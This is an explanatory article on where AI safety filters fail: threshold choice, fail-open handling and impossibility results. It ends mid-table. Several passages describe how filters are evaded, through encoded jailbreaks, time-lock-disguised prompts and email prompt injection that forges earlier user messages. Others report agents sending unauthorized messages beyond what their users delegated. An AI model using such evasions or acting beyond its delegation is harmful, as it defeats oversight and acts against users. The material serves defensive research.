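# Choosing where a safety defense fails when some failure is unavoidable

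## What does it mean to choose where a defense fails?

In AI safety, a filter is any mechanism that inspects a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, and passes, blocks, rewrites or redirects it. Companies put filters around chatbots and coding assistants to keep people from using them for harmful purposes such as weapons work and computer break-ins. Filters let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones, and a designer can lower one error only so far without raising the other. Ray (2026) sets out this limit formally in *What Can Be Enforced?*.

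Designers who cannot eliminate a defense's mistakes can still influence where they occur. They choose the training examples and the point at which the filter acts, and they write the code that runs when the filter breaks down. Choosing where a defense fails means making these decisions based on where the remaining mistakes will occur, so that a chatbot, for example, errs more often on questions about lock-picking and less often on questions about nerve gas.

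### From request to score to action

In most filters, a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, scores how strongly a request resembles harmful ones, and a rule determines the response from that score. In Ray's notation, the filter flags a request when *s* ≥ *θ*, where *s* is the score and *θ* is the threshold, and a gate then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones.

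Commercial filters follow this pattern with coarser scores. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents the filter on its Azure OpenAI service, describes classifiers that read both the user's prompt and the model's answer. They grade each as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a prompt reaches a filtered grade, the service returns an error message instead of an answer. Google's equivalent, Model Armor, uses confidence levels, and Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows that the customer also chooses, separately, whether a detection blocks the request or is only logged. A filter can therefore detect a harmful request and still let it through because the customer has set it to inspect rather than block.

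A miss is a harmful request or answer that the filter lets through. A wrongful block is a harmless request that the filter stops or downgrades. Researchers mostly call these "false negatives" and "false positives", as does *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for filtering models. *TRACE* warns that too many misses expose users to unsafe content and too many wrongful blocks make a product tiresome to use. JDA (2026) describes a wrongful block in *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, a complaint posted on a Microsoft support forum. A forensic engineering firm had built an assistant to search its case files, and searches for forklift accidents kept failing because the violence filter reacted to factual descriptions of injuries, the same descriptions that appear in court records and insurance claims.

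The two error rates have different denominators. The miss rate is the share of *harmful* requests that get through, and the wrongful block rate is the share of *harmless* requests that the filter stops. When nearly all requests are harmless, a wrongful block rate of 1 percent can produce far more errors than a miss rate of 10 percent.

All the inputs on which a defense errs, in either direction, make up its failure set:

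F = {harmful inputs that pass} ∪ {harmless inputs that the filter stops}

A defense's failures form a set of requests. Two filters can fail on the same number of requests without failing on any of the same ones.

### How many, which ones, and what then

People who compare filters usually ask how many times each one fails. They less often ask which inputs it fails on or what happens when it fails, and knowing the number of failures doesn't answer either question.

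A hypothetical example shows the difference. A public assistant receives mostly everyday health questions (can I take these two painkillers together?), a fair number of software security questions (how does this kind of attack on a website work?) and a few about dangerous pathogens. In one week it gets 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its owners are choosing between two filters and have roughly estimated how much harm one missed harmful request does in each field. All the numbers, including those in the table, are made up.

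| | Health | Software security | Pathogens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 7,900 | 1,800 | 200 | 9,900 |
| Harmful requests | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Misses, filter A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Misses, filter B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrongful blocks, filter A | 19 | 30 | 50 | 99 |
| Wrongful blocks, filter B | 60 | 34 | 5 | 99 |
| Harm per miss, in points | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | |

Both filters have a miss rate of 10 percent and a wrongful block rate of 1 percent, so they score the same on the usual measures. But filter A's misses add up to 46 points of harm, while filter B's add up to 5,041, about 110 times as much, nearly all of it from five pathogen requests.

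The size of that gap depends on the points, which people may dispute. But filter A's misses do less harm than B's as long as missing a pathogen request is even slightly worse than missing a health request. Both filters miss four software requests, so their misses differ only in that A misses five more health requests and B misses five more pathogen requests.

Filter A blocks 50 of the 200 harmless pathogen questions, which a microbiology student would notice at once. Filter B blocks only five of them, but it turns away three times as many people with health questions as Filter A does.

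The points in the last row stand for severity: how much harm a miss does, compared with what the person could have done without it. An answer that repeats a school textbook has low severity even if its subject is frightening. (Microsoft uses the same word for its four grades, but those describe the text itself. A gory scene in a novel may earn a high grade and hurt nobody.)

Real systems show both kinds of difference. *BoardSafety* (2026) found failures concentrated on particular inputs when it tested how well six language models judge safety questions about electronic development boards, the small circuit boards on which engineers build prototypes. In one test condition, all six models gave the wrong verdict on the same 27 scenarios, and 26 of these lacked information needed for a sound judgment. No model got more than 19.5 percent of such incomplete cases right. An overall accuracy figure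 would not show this pattern. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industry, also objects to single scores, because two systems with equal totals may fail differently. One may go wrong when its evidence is poor, while the other only picks acceptable but less useful actions.

For consequences the best measurement comes from a neighboring field, factual errors by language models. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 questions to each of 21 models and had the answers graded from 0 (correct) to 4 (outright fabrication). To describe how fast the bad errors thin out, Wang borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes:

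log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − b·m

Here N is the number of errors of severity *m* or worse, and a small *b* means that grave errors make up a larger share. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate, 0.586, but slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. On the fitted curves, each further point of severity cuts the number of errors by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 for Ministral-14B. Out of 210 pairs of models, Wang reports 85 with nearly equal error rates and clearly different slopes using human raters' grades, and 31 using AI judges' grades. The lower count seems safer to rely on, since the human raters graded only 519 answers from 15 of the models. Even so, 31 pairs are enough to show that models with nearly equal error rates can differ greatly in how bad their errors are.

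### Failing open and failing closed

A filter can also crash, time out or return gibberish, and the product around it still has to handle the request. Engineers say the product fails open if it lets the request through and fails closed if it rejects it. The same terms apply when the filter runs but gives no clear verdict.

The source usually cited for failing closed is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access unless a rule grants it. The argument for this default is that mistakes are easier to notice. If a programmer makes a mistake in a rule that grants access, the system refuses someone who should have access,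 and the fault soon surfaces. If the system instead admits everyone except those a rule excludes, a mistake in that rule can let the wrong person in, and normal use may never reveal it.

The principle is hard to apply to AI filters. It isn't possible to list every question that a chatbot for the general public may answer, so its filter blocks the requests it recognizes as harmful and allows the rest, which is the arrangement Saltzer and Schroeder advised against. Harmful requests that the filter doesn't recognize get through even when it is working normally. Blocking requests during an outage does not fix this problem, which is much larger than the one outages create.

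Refusing access is not always safe, either. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrated fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. But the same door has to open for the people inside when there is a fire. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, attributed the problem to an unstated assumption in the 1975 paper that the purpose of a computer system is to give people information. Under that assumption, refusing a person access leaves her no worse off, because she still knows whatever she knew before. The assumption fails for software that controls physical things. Massacci's examples include apartment blocks in Lappeenranta, Finland, where a network attack made the heating controllers restart endlessly until the heating shut down, and the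 Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots could not take back control from the anti-stall software.

Refusing health questions seems less safe than this reasoning suggests, even though the invented assistant only gives out information. A parent who asks at night about a child's fever and gets an error message may well be worse off than if the assistant had answered. It is hard to think of a comparable loss from a few minutes' outage when the question is about growing a pathogen. A single rule for the whole product would ignore that difference, though Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

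Companies have made opposite choices. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter meant to keep confidential data out of the prompts programmers send to AI coding assistants. It blocks the prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds (the default), cannot be reached or returns an answer the program cannot interpret. The reason given is that a leak cannot be undone, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. Azure OpenAI and Google Cloud's agent platform instead let requests through, which keeps the product running when the filter fails. On Azure OpenAI, a request "still completes without content filtering" when the filter is down or too slow, and Microsoft advises customers to check the response for an error notice. Google Cloud skips its filter, Model Armor, when it is unreachable or malfunctions, and acknowledges that unscreened prompts and answers can get through.

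Failing open can also defeat later safeguards. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examines 40 popular open-source agents, programs that let a language model choose and carry out actions. One of them, Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI, has an optional check in which a model decides whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The check returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails. Two later safeguards fail closed when a checker crashes, but they are never triggered because the check has already turned the crash into an ordinary approval.

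Weng and colleagues counted 146 cases of such fail-open handling across 30 of the 40 systems. Attackers could in principle exploit 23 of them, but repairing the fail-open handling itself would have made the attack harder in only one of those 23.

### When nobody decides

A product has a failure set even if its team never discusses any of this. The invented assistant misses all 100 harmful requests, including the ten about pathogens, if it has no filter. A filter that blocks everything misses none but wrongly turns away 9,900 people. Ray points out that blocking everything can satisfy a statistical guarantee against misses, and calls the guarantee vacuous in that case. Any design a company might actually ship lies between these two and makes both kinds of error, in some proportion and on some particular requests.

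Often the vendor has already chosen a default. Microsoft's standard configuration blocks content graded medium or high in all four categories, so a customer who never opens the settings lets through whatever the classifiers grade as low. One of the commands that attach Model Armor to Google's agent platform sets it to inspect only, so the filter blocks nothing until somebody changes that setting. Even within one company, two customers who use the same filter and never think about how it fails could get opposite behavior during the same outage. On Google's agent platform, a request goes ahead if Model Armor is unreachable, whereas in Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, an interface to another Google product, a customer who leaves the failure mode unspecified gets "fail closed".

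In other cases, a programmer may choose how a defense fails without realizing it. STORM, a research agent in Weng and colleagues' sample, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests a reply of "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The program then checks only whether the reply begins with "No". A lowercase "no" approves the topic, and so does a reply in which the model declines to discuss it. An error in the same function rejects the topic. STORM thus fails closed when something crashes and open when the answer is unclear, which probably nobody intended.

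Training can also determine where a filter fails without anyone noticing. Suppose the team behind the invented assistant tunes its filter only to maximize accuracy over the whole week's traffic. Of the 10,000 requests, 210 are pathogen questions, some harmless and some harmful. A filter that got all 210 wrong and everything else right would still be 97.9 percent accurate.

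## Why can't a filter catch everything, and what choice does that leave?

If a filter gets every pathogen question wrong, better training would fix most of the problem. But some errors remain however carefully a team trains its filter, and researchers have traced them to geometry, limited computing power and ambiguity. The geometric argument applies to filters that rewrite prompts smoothly instead of blocking them. The computing power argument applies to harmful requests disguised in a way that the AI model can decode but the filter in front of it, which runs on less computing power, cannot. Ambiguity arises when a researcher and an attacker type the same words. Designers can avoid some of the assumptions behind these arguments. Where they can't, their control over where the errors fall varies widely.

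### A filter that rewrites prompts

The geometric argument is a theorem, set out in *The Defense Trilemma*, whose authors checked the proof with the software Lean. The filter in it never refuses a request. It turns each prompt into another prompt, or leaves it as it is, and the model answers whatever comes out. Three properties seem desirable in such a filter:

- Continuity: similar prompts come out as similar prompts.
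- Utility preservation: harmless prompts come out unchanged.
- Completeness: every prompt that comes out gets a safe answer.

No filter can have all three properties if the prompts form one connected space that includes both safe and unsafe prompts, and the harm of the model's answers varies continuously across it.

In the simplest case, each prompt is a point *x* on a line from 0 to 1, and the harm of the model's answer is f(x) = x. An answer is safe if its harm is below a limit τ = 0.5, which is separate from the threshold *θ* on the filter's score. Let D(x) be the prompt that comes out when *x* goes in.

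Utility preservation means that D(x) = x for every *x* below 0.5, so 0.49 comes out as 0.49 and 0.499 as 0.499. D is continuous, so it can't jump at 0.5, and D(0.5) must be the number these outputs approach, which is 0.5. The harm there is 0.5, which is not below the limit, so the filter is not complete.

A failure at a single point is minor. Suppose the filter reflects everything from the limit upward, so that D(x) = 1 − x for x ≥ 0.5. This filter is continuous, leaves the safe prompts unchanged, and turns the worst prompt, 1, into the most harmless one, 0. Only the prompt at exactly 0.5 still gets an unsafe answer, and the filter would have no failures if the definition counted a harm of 0.5 as safe.

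### The general proof

The same reasoning works in any space of prompts X that is connected (it doesn't fall into separate pieces) and Hausdorff (any two different points have neighborhoods that don't overlap), as long as X contains at least one prompt with harm below τ and one with harm above it. Let S be the set of safe prompts, those with f(x) < τ.

1. Consider all the prompts that D leaves unchanged. Because D is continuous and X is Hausdorff, this set is closed: it contains every point that its members come arbitrarily near to.
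2. D leaves every safe prompt unchanged. By step 1, it also leaves unchanged every point that safe prompts come arbitrarily near to.
3. Because f is continuous, S is open: a small enough change to a safe prompt leaves it safe. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. S is neither of these, so it isn't closed, and some point *z* outside S has safe prompts arbitrarily near it.
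4. The harm at *z* cannot exceed τ, since prompts with harm below τ come arbitrarily near. It cannot be less than τ either, since *z* is outside S. So f(z) = τ.
5. By step 2, D(z) = z. The prompt that comes out has harm τ, and D is not complete.

The proof places a failure exactly at the limit, which seems to leave designers a good deal of control. If they can set τ so low that an answer at the limit is harmless, as the paper advises, the failure hardly matters.

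But the proof doesn't guarantee that the other failures are equally mild. Suppose the harm rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at *x* = 1, like two harmless subjects with a dangerous one between them. The filter leaves both ends of the line unchanged. Since D is continuous and runs from 0 to 1, it equals 0.5 somewhere, so the filter turns at least one prompt into the most harmful one on the line. With more dimensions, the filter can sometimes route prompts around the dangerous region.

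### How far the failure spreads

Two further results describe the surroundings of *z*. They require limits on how abruptly the harm and the filter can change. Let the harm change by at most *L* per unit of distance between prompts, and let D stretch distances by at most a factor *K*. Then, for any prompt *x*,

|f(D(x)) − τ| ≤ L · K · dist(x, z)

D leaves *z* unchanged, so D(x) lies within *K* · dist(x, z) of *z*, and its harm differs from the harm at *z* by at most *L* times that distance. Prompts close to *z* therefore come out with harm close to the limit. In the reflection example, *L* and *K* are both 1, and a prompt at 0.51 comes out at 0.49. Its answer is safe by only 0.01, the largest margin the bound allows.

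The second result does produce unsafe answers. By the triangle inequality, D moves a prompt *x* by at most (K + 1) · dist(x, z). Suppose the harm changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance along the paths on which D moves prompts. Then the filter can lower the harm of *x* by at most ℓ(K + 1) · dist(x, z), and *x* stays unsafe whenever

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · dist(x, z)

If one prompt satisfies this inequality, so does a whole region around it, called the persistent unsafe region. This region exists only if the harm climbs steeply away from *z* in one direction while the filter moves prompts in other directions, along which the harm barely changes. If the harm is just as steep along the filter's paths, ℓ equals *L* and the inequality never holds, because the harm cannot climb faster than *L*. This is why the line has no such region.

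A designer can avoid this result by moving prompts in the direction that reduces harm fastest, or by making the filter more abrupt, which raises *K*. Randomizing the rewrite doesn't remove the boundary failure as long as the average harm still varies continuously from prompt to prompt. Neither does checking again at every turn of a conversation, because the same proof applies at each turn.

### Outright blocking is outside the theorem

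Each assumption is necessary, and a simple example shows what becomes possible without it.

| Assumption dropped | A filter that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Connected space | Only two prompts exist, 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful), and D turns both into 0. |
| Continuity | On the line, D(x) = x below 0.5 and D(x) = 0 from 0.5 upward. |
| Utility preservation | D turns every prompt into the same harmless one. |
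| Completeness | D changes nothing, and harmful prompts stay harmful. |

The second row matters most in practice. A filter that blocks requests jumps at its threshold from passing a request unchanged to refusing it. *The Defense Trilemma* treats such a "hard rejecter" as discontinuous. The filters that Microsoft and Google sell can block outright, so the theorem doesn't show that they must fail.

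The theorem doesn't show that they can succeed, either. The filter in the second row makes no errors because it jumps at exactly the point where answers become harmful. Building it would require knowing precisely how harmful every prompt is. Real filters estimate harm from the text, and when the estimate is wrong, the jump comes in the wrong place. The theorem doesn't address that problem, since it holds even for a designer who knows f perfectly.

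### Tests on a grid of prompts

The paper that presents the theorem also tests it on gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The test arranged prompts on a 25-by-25 grid by how indirectly each one asked for something unsafe and how much it appealed to authority. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers. After 400 evaluations, 82 cells had harm scores, and 66 of those scores were above the limit of 0.5.

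The first test used the identity filter, which changes nothing. The predicted set of persistent unsafe cells matched the actual set, 66 out of 66. This match was guaranteed, because ℓ is 0 for the identity filter and the inequality reduces to f(x) > 0.5, which is also the definition of an unsafe cell. The match confirms that the software works but is no evidence for the theorem.

A second test used a smooth filter that did move prompts, but almost sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which harm fell fastest. No designer would choose such a filter except to test this theorem. On a smoothed version of the harm scores, the theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe. All 3 did, along with 65 others. This is consistent with the theorem, which identifies only some of the cells that must stay unsafe, but because it predicted only 3 of the 68, it is a poor guide to where this filter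 fails.

The experiment also included discontinuous filters, which could move a cell by a limited number of grid steps. With a reach of one step, 55 cells stayed unsafe. The number fell to 29 with three steps, 3 with five and zero with eight. So a filter that can jump far enough can clear the whole grid, as the theory allows. But the task was easier than it would be in deployment, where a filter has to handle prompts that nobody has scored, because the cells' harm scores were already available.

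### Does continuity suit text?

Text does not vary continuously. Changing one word can turn a harmless question into a harmful one, with no prompt halfway between the two. A continuous function can always fit a finite set of harm scores, and the theorem's extension to real data relies on this. But the failure that the theorem then guarantees may lie at a point that doesn't correspond to any text a person could type. Assuming continuity seems more natural for a defense that adjusts the vectors into which a language model converts text, because vectors can vary by arbitrarily small amounts.

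Another version of the proof covers finite sets of prompts and doesn't assume continuity. Suppose a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns an unsafe prompt *u* into a safe one, D(u). If someone types D(u) directly, the filter leaves it unchanged, so D(D(u)) = D(u). The filter has now merged two different prompts, *u* and D(u), into one. A complete filter therefore has to merge some prompts, and a filter that never merges any leaves every unsafe prompt unsafe.

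Merging prompts has only a small drawback. A filter that replaces a thousand weapons questions with one bland question has merged them, as its owners intended, but the model no longer receives any sign of whether the bland question began as an attack. A company that wants to study attacks therefore has to log prompts before the filter rewrites them. So the geometry places few limits on filters of actual text, and the serious difficulty is judging which prompts are harmful.

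### Harmful requests in disguise

One obstacle is that judging a prompt may take more computation than the filter has available. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that run much faster than the model they protect. In MIT lecture notes on the result (2026), the model runs for *t* steps and the filter for *t*^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε = 1/2, the filter can run for a million steps when the model runs for a trillion. Commercial filters tend to be smaller than the models they protect because a large filter would add delay and cost. Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter model, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

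They first prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a second source of prompts that make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set number of steps to solve, and the steps have to follow one another, so that extra machines don't help. The original version asks for

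r^(2^t) mod n

where *n* is the product of two large primes. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* over and over, *t* times, while the person who chose them can take a shortcut. The proof also needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, to make the puzzle look like random noise. Nobody has proved that either of these exists, though much of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions. In the construction, a puzzle inside an ordinary-looking prompt conceals a harmful instruction. The model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't.

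This leaves designers almost no control over which of the disguised requests get through. If a filter passed 99 percent of innocent prompts and only half of the disguised ones, its verdicts would distinguish the two groups, which the theorem rules out. The two pass rates must be practically equal, so a filter that wrongly blocks 1 percent of these innocent prompts misses about 99 percent of the disguised ones. The construction works for any harmful instruction, so the attacker chooses the subject, and a question about nerve gas gets through as often as one about lock-picking. Designers cannot make the filter stricter on nerve gas, because nothing that the filter can compute in time reveals the subject.

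Developers can still give the filter as much computing power as the model or access to the model's internal workings, or they can limit what the model can do for any user. They could also restrict the prompts. The theorem requires a great variety of innocent prompts, so it doesn't cover a product whose users pick questions from a short menu. However, few people would want such a chatbot.

It is unclear how far this applies to real products. The model in the proof has a special mode that searches each prompt for a puzzle and obeys what it finds, and Ball and colleagues concede that this behavior is "stylized". They argue that an outside party who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works on every possible model, so one counterexample is enough. That argument works well for a regulator, but it is weaker for a company that filters its own model and can examine how the model behaves.

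Their experiments give some support to the practical worry. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, 34 percent got past an earlier version of Llama Guard when left unencoded, and 66 to 88 percent did in various simple encodings. ShieldGemma, a small filter from Google, missed 79 percent of the unencoded prompts and 78 to 92 percent of the encoded ones. The encoding results show attackers exploiting the gap that the theorem describes, between what a filter can read and what a model can, although simple encodings are far weaker than time-lock puzzles. The high miss rates on plain text have nothing to do with cryptography. Fairoze and colleagues later used a related disguise, inspired by the theorem, to get harmful answers from Google's Gemini 2.5, xAI's Grok 3 and other commercial models.

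Filters that read the model's answers as well as the prompts have limits too, even though the model has to undo the disguise before it can respond. Ball and colleagues' second theorem shows that for every model and prompt, there exist another model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can separate the second model's harmful answers from ordinary ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result depends on the measure of harm, which may take far longer to evaluate than the filter has. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the firm away from certain kinds of clients. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize in an answer, so the theorem gives little reason to doubt a filter that looks for plainly written weapons instructions.

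A third theorem concerns filters that edit prompts, and unlike the trilemma, it doesn't require the edits to be continuous. It draws on watermarking, the practice of hiding a detectable mark in generated text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, so can a hidden instruction, and a filter limited to those edits cannot reliably remove the instruction.

Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety must match or exceed resources for capability. Their theorems only partly support this. They show that a much weaker filter fails against some models, but they don't show that an equally strong one would succeed.

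### Programs that no checker can judge

Filters for coding assistants and agents face a stricter version of the limit, which no amount of computing power removes. Rice's theorem (1953) establishes that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will behave in a given way when it runs. The only exceptions are trivial questions, whose answer is the same for all programs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) applies this to guardrails on the output of language models. Letting the checker make random choices doesn't help, according to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). If a randomized checker were right with a probability of at least two thirds on every program, a checker that makes no random choices could be right every time, which Rice's theorem rules out.

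Designers have much more control here than they do over disguised prompts. A gate can admit only programs that it can certify as safe, so that its only errors are wrongful blocks. Designers can also choose which kinds of safe program it should learn to certify first. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* warns that some of the refused programs may be needed for safety, such as an urgent security patch.

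The limit also applies to checkers that must handle all possible programs, while a company may need to check only a narrow class. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that such computational limits do not make every restricted system hard to verify. For example, a checker can find out what a program does with a given input in its first million steps by running it for that many steps.

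### The same words from different people

Someone developing a vaccine and someone hoping to spread a disease can ask the same question about a pathogen in the same words. A filter that receives only the words has to treat them alike, however much computing power it has. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people are justified in relying on AI systems, gives the general condition that a guard can avoid all errors only if, in every group of cases it can't tell apart, all are acceptable or all are unacceptable.

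Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, develop this argument for AI agents that handle email. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something an agent will read, to make the agent do what its user never asked for. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. An agent that accepts such claims will accept false ones, but disregarding them all would mean disregarding true ones too.

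Their analysis borrows from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. An attacker can misstate any of these, or can influence the agent's judgment without misstating them, for example by writing that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take the account elsewhere. If that is true, a quick reply serves the user, but the agent may have no way to check.

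The formal version takes a few lines. Suppose an agent receives exactly the same information in two situations, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has faked the appearance of the first. Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts on that information. It cannot behave differently in the two situations, so

P(act | attack) + P(block | legitimate) = p + (1 − p) = 1

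At least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. If the agent follows a fixed rule, one of them is certain.

The equation is correct, but the theorem applies only if such pairs of situations occur. Checking a cryptographic signature, looking at company records or asking the user can distinguish the two situations, and the theorem then no longer applies to that pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim to have proved that such pairs occur in every deployment, but they expect the problem to persist for fully autonomous agents, because attackers can invent an open-ended range of claims while each check covers only some of them. That seems likely, but it is a forecast and doesn't follow from the theorem.

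Their best-known measurement bears on this less directly than it seems. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version said the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply, and the other only invited a reply. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites the result beside Ball and colleagues' theorems to support its claim that alignment is not solvable. But the two versions contain different words, so a detector trained on such emails might well learn to separate them. It still couldn't tell a true claim of permission from a false one in the same words, which is the case the theorem covers.

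A second experiment comes closer. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revised them after each failure. In 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, it eventually got the assistant to send a message the user had not authorized, compared with 0.67 percent for the unrevised emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user, and the assistant could not check who had written the quoted text.

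Other tests by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that some of these agents' seemingly unavoidable errors come from ambiguity that better information or clearer instructions can remove. Without a record of earlier requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 percent of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated. With a record of earlier legitimate requests, it carried out 7.0 percent. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2 to 24.5 percent. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 sent unapproved messages to outsiders in 34 percent of scenarios, but in none once the user had said that such messages needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65 to 12 percent.

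Most real cases lie between perfect disguise and perfect clarity. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, use a standard formula from statistics for this middle ground. Suppose two sources produce equally many items, and TV measures how much their outputs differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The lowest error rate that anyone can achieve in guessing an item's source is

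½ (1 − TV)

The best possible guesser is wrong 5 percent of the time when the total variation distance (TV) is 0.9, and half the time when it is 0. These rates match the average of the two error probabilities in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's equation.

Pant and colleagues apply the formula to a language model that must distinguish its developer's instructions from outside text. The model represents both with the same kind of internal vectors. The vectors for single words certainly overlap, since instructions and emails both contain "the" and "you". Deeper in the model, the vectors also carry context, and Pant and colleagues assume but don't prove that they still overlap. A system can avoid the result by processing trusted and untrusted text separately, or by having an ordinary program outside the model decide what the agent may do.

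Where a filter still can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, designers decide who bears its errors. One policy is to refuse everything that might be harmful. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, even the most permissive filter that misses nothing harmful accepts a request only if every situation that could lie behind it is acceptable. For a public chatbot, that would mean refusing many honest people, including nearly everyone with a question about computer security.

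But a team can apply different policies to different subjects. Suppose the invented assistant receives one software question and one pathogen question 20 times each in a week, always in the same words. For each question, 19 of the senders are honest and one is an attacker. The team can answer the software question and block the pathogen question, or do the reverse. Either choice results in one miss and 19 wrongful blocks, but on the invented severity figures, the first does 10 points of harm and the second does 1,000.

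## Where should the threshold go when the two errors cost different amounts?

Under the invented severity figures, the assistant should almost certainly block the pathogen question. The software question is harder because the decision depends on how much harm it does to turn away 19 honest people in order to stop one attacker. At 1 point per person, that harm is 19 points, which exceeds the 10 points of harm from a miss, so the assistant should answer. A team can write this comparison once as a formula and apply it to every request its filter scores.

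### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_block the cost of a wrongful block. Correct decisions cost nothing. Passing the request has an expected cost of p · C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

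The right-hand side is the cost-weighted threshold. If a wrongful block costs 1 and a miss costs 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. One of the 20 senders is an attacker, which is also 5 percent, so answering and refusing have the same expected cost. If a miss costs 9,999, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent, and one attacker among 10,000 senders is enough to reach it.

The usual source for this rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which derives it for any classifier that sorts cases into two groups. Elkan points out that it can be right to treat a case as belonging to the less probable group, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In one of his examples, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns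 2 percent if it approves a legitimate one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15 percent, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4 percent.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Suppose a team charges 19 points for a miss and 1 point for each wrongful block, because the person loses an answer, and also credits 1 point for each harmless question answered. Counting the same answer twice raises the team's threshold from 5 percent to 2/21, or 9.5 percent.

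### The price behind a threshold

The formula also works backward. If a filter acts at a probability *t*, its owners are behaving as if

C_miss / C_block = (1 − t) / t

A threshold of 50 percent is right if a miss is exactly as bad as a wrongful block. A threshold of 10 percent is right if a miss is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. People who have never discussed how bad each error is can use these ratios to check whether they agree with their current threshold.

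*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the same reasoning without the algebra. Claude usually cannot verify who is asking, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. This makes Claude's decisions "more like policies than individual choices". If the message asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined, most senders are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can answer.

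For some tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to decline even if only 1 in 1,000 users, or 1 in 1 million, could use the help to hurt others. Under the formula, declining at 1 in 1,000 makes sense if a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, and declining at 1 in 1 million makes sense if it is at least 999,999 times as bad. Claude may help with other tasks even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. In those cases, a wrongful block is worse than a miss.

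Under the constitution, Claude should consider more than the harm a response would add. It should hesitate over a request for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find them elsewhere, because helping readily would be out of character. The added harm alone would be little reason for a filter to block that request.

### One budget for several subjects

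Companies often limit the number of wrongful blocks they will tolerate without estimating how much harm each one does. Suppose the team behind the invented assistant allows 100 wrongful blocks a week and divides them among subjects in batches of 20. The table shows, again with made-up figures, how many more harmful requests each batch would catch in each subject.

| Batch of 20 wrongful blocks | Health | Software security | Pathogens |
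|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 30 | 6 |
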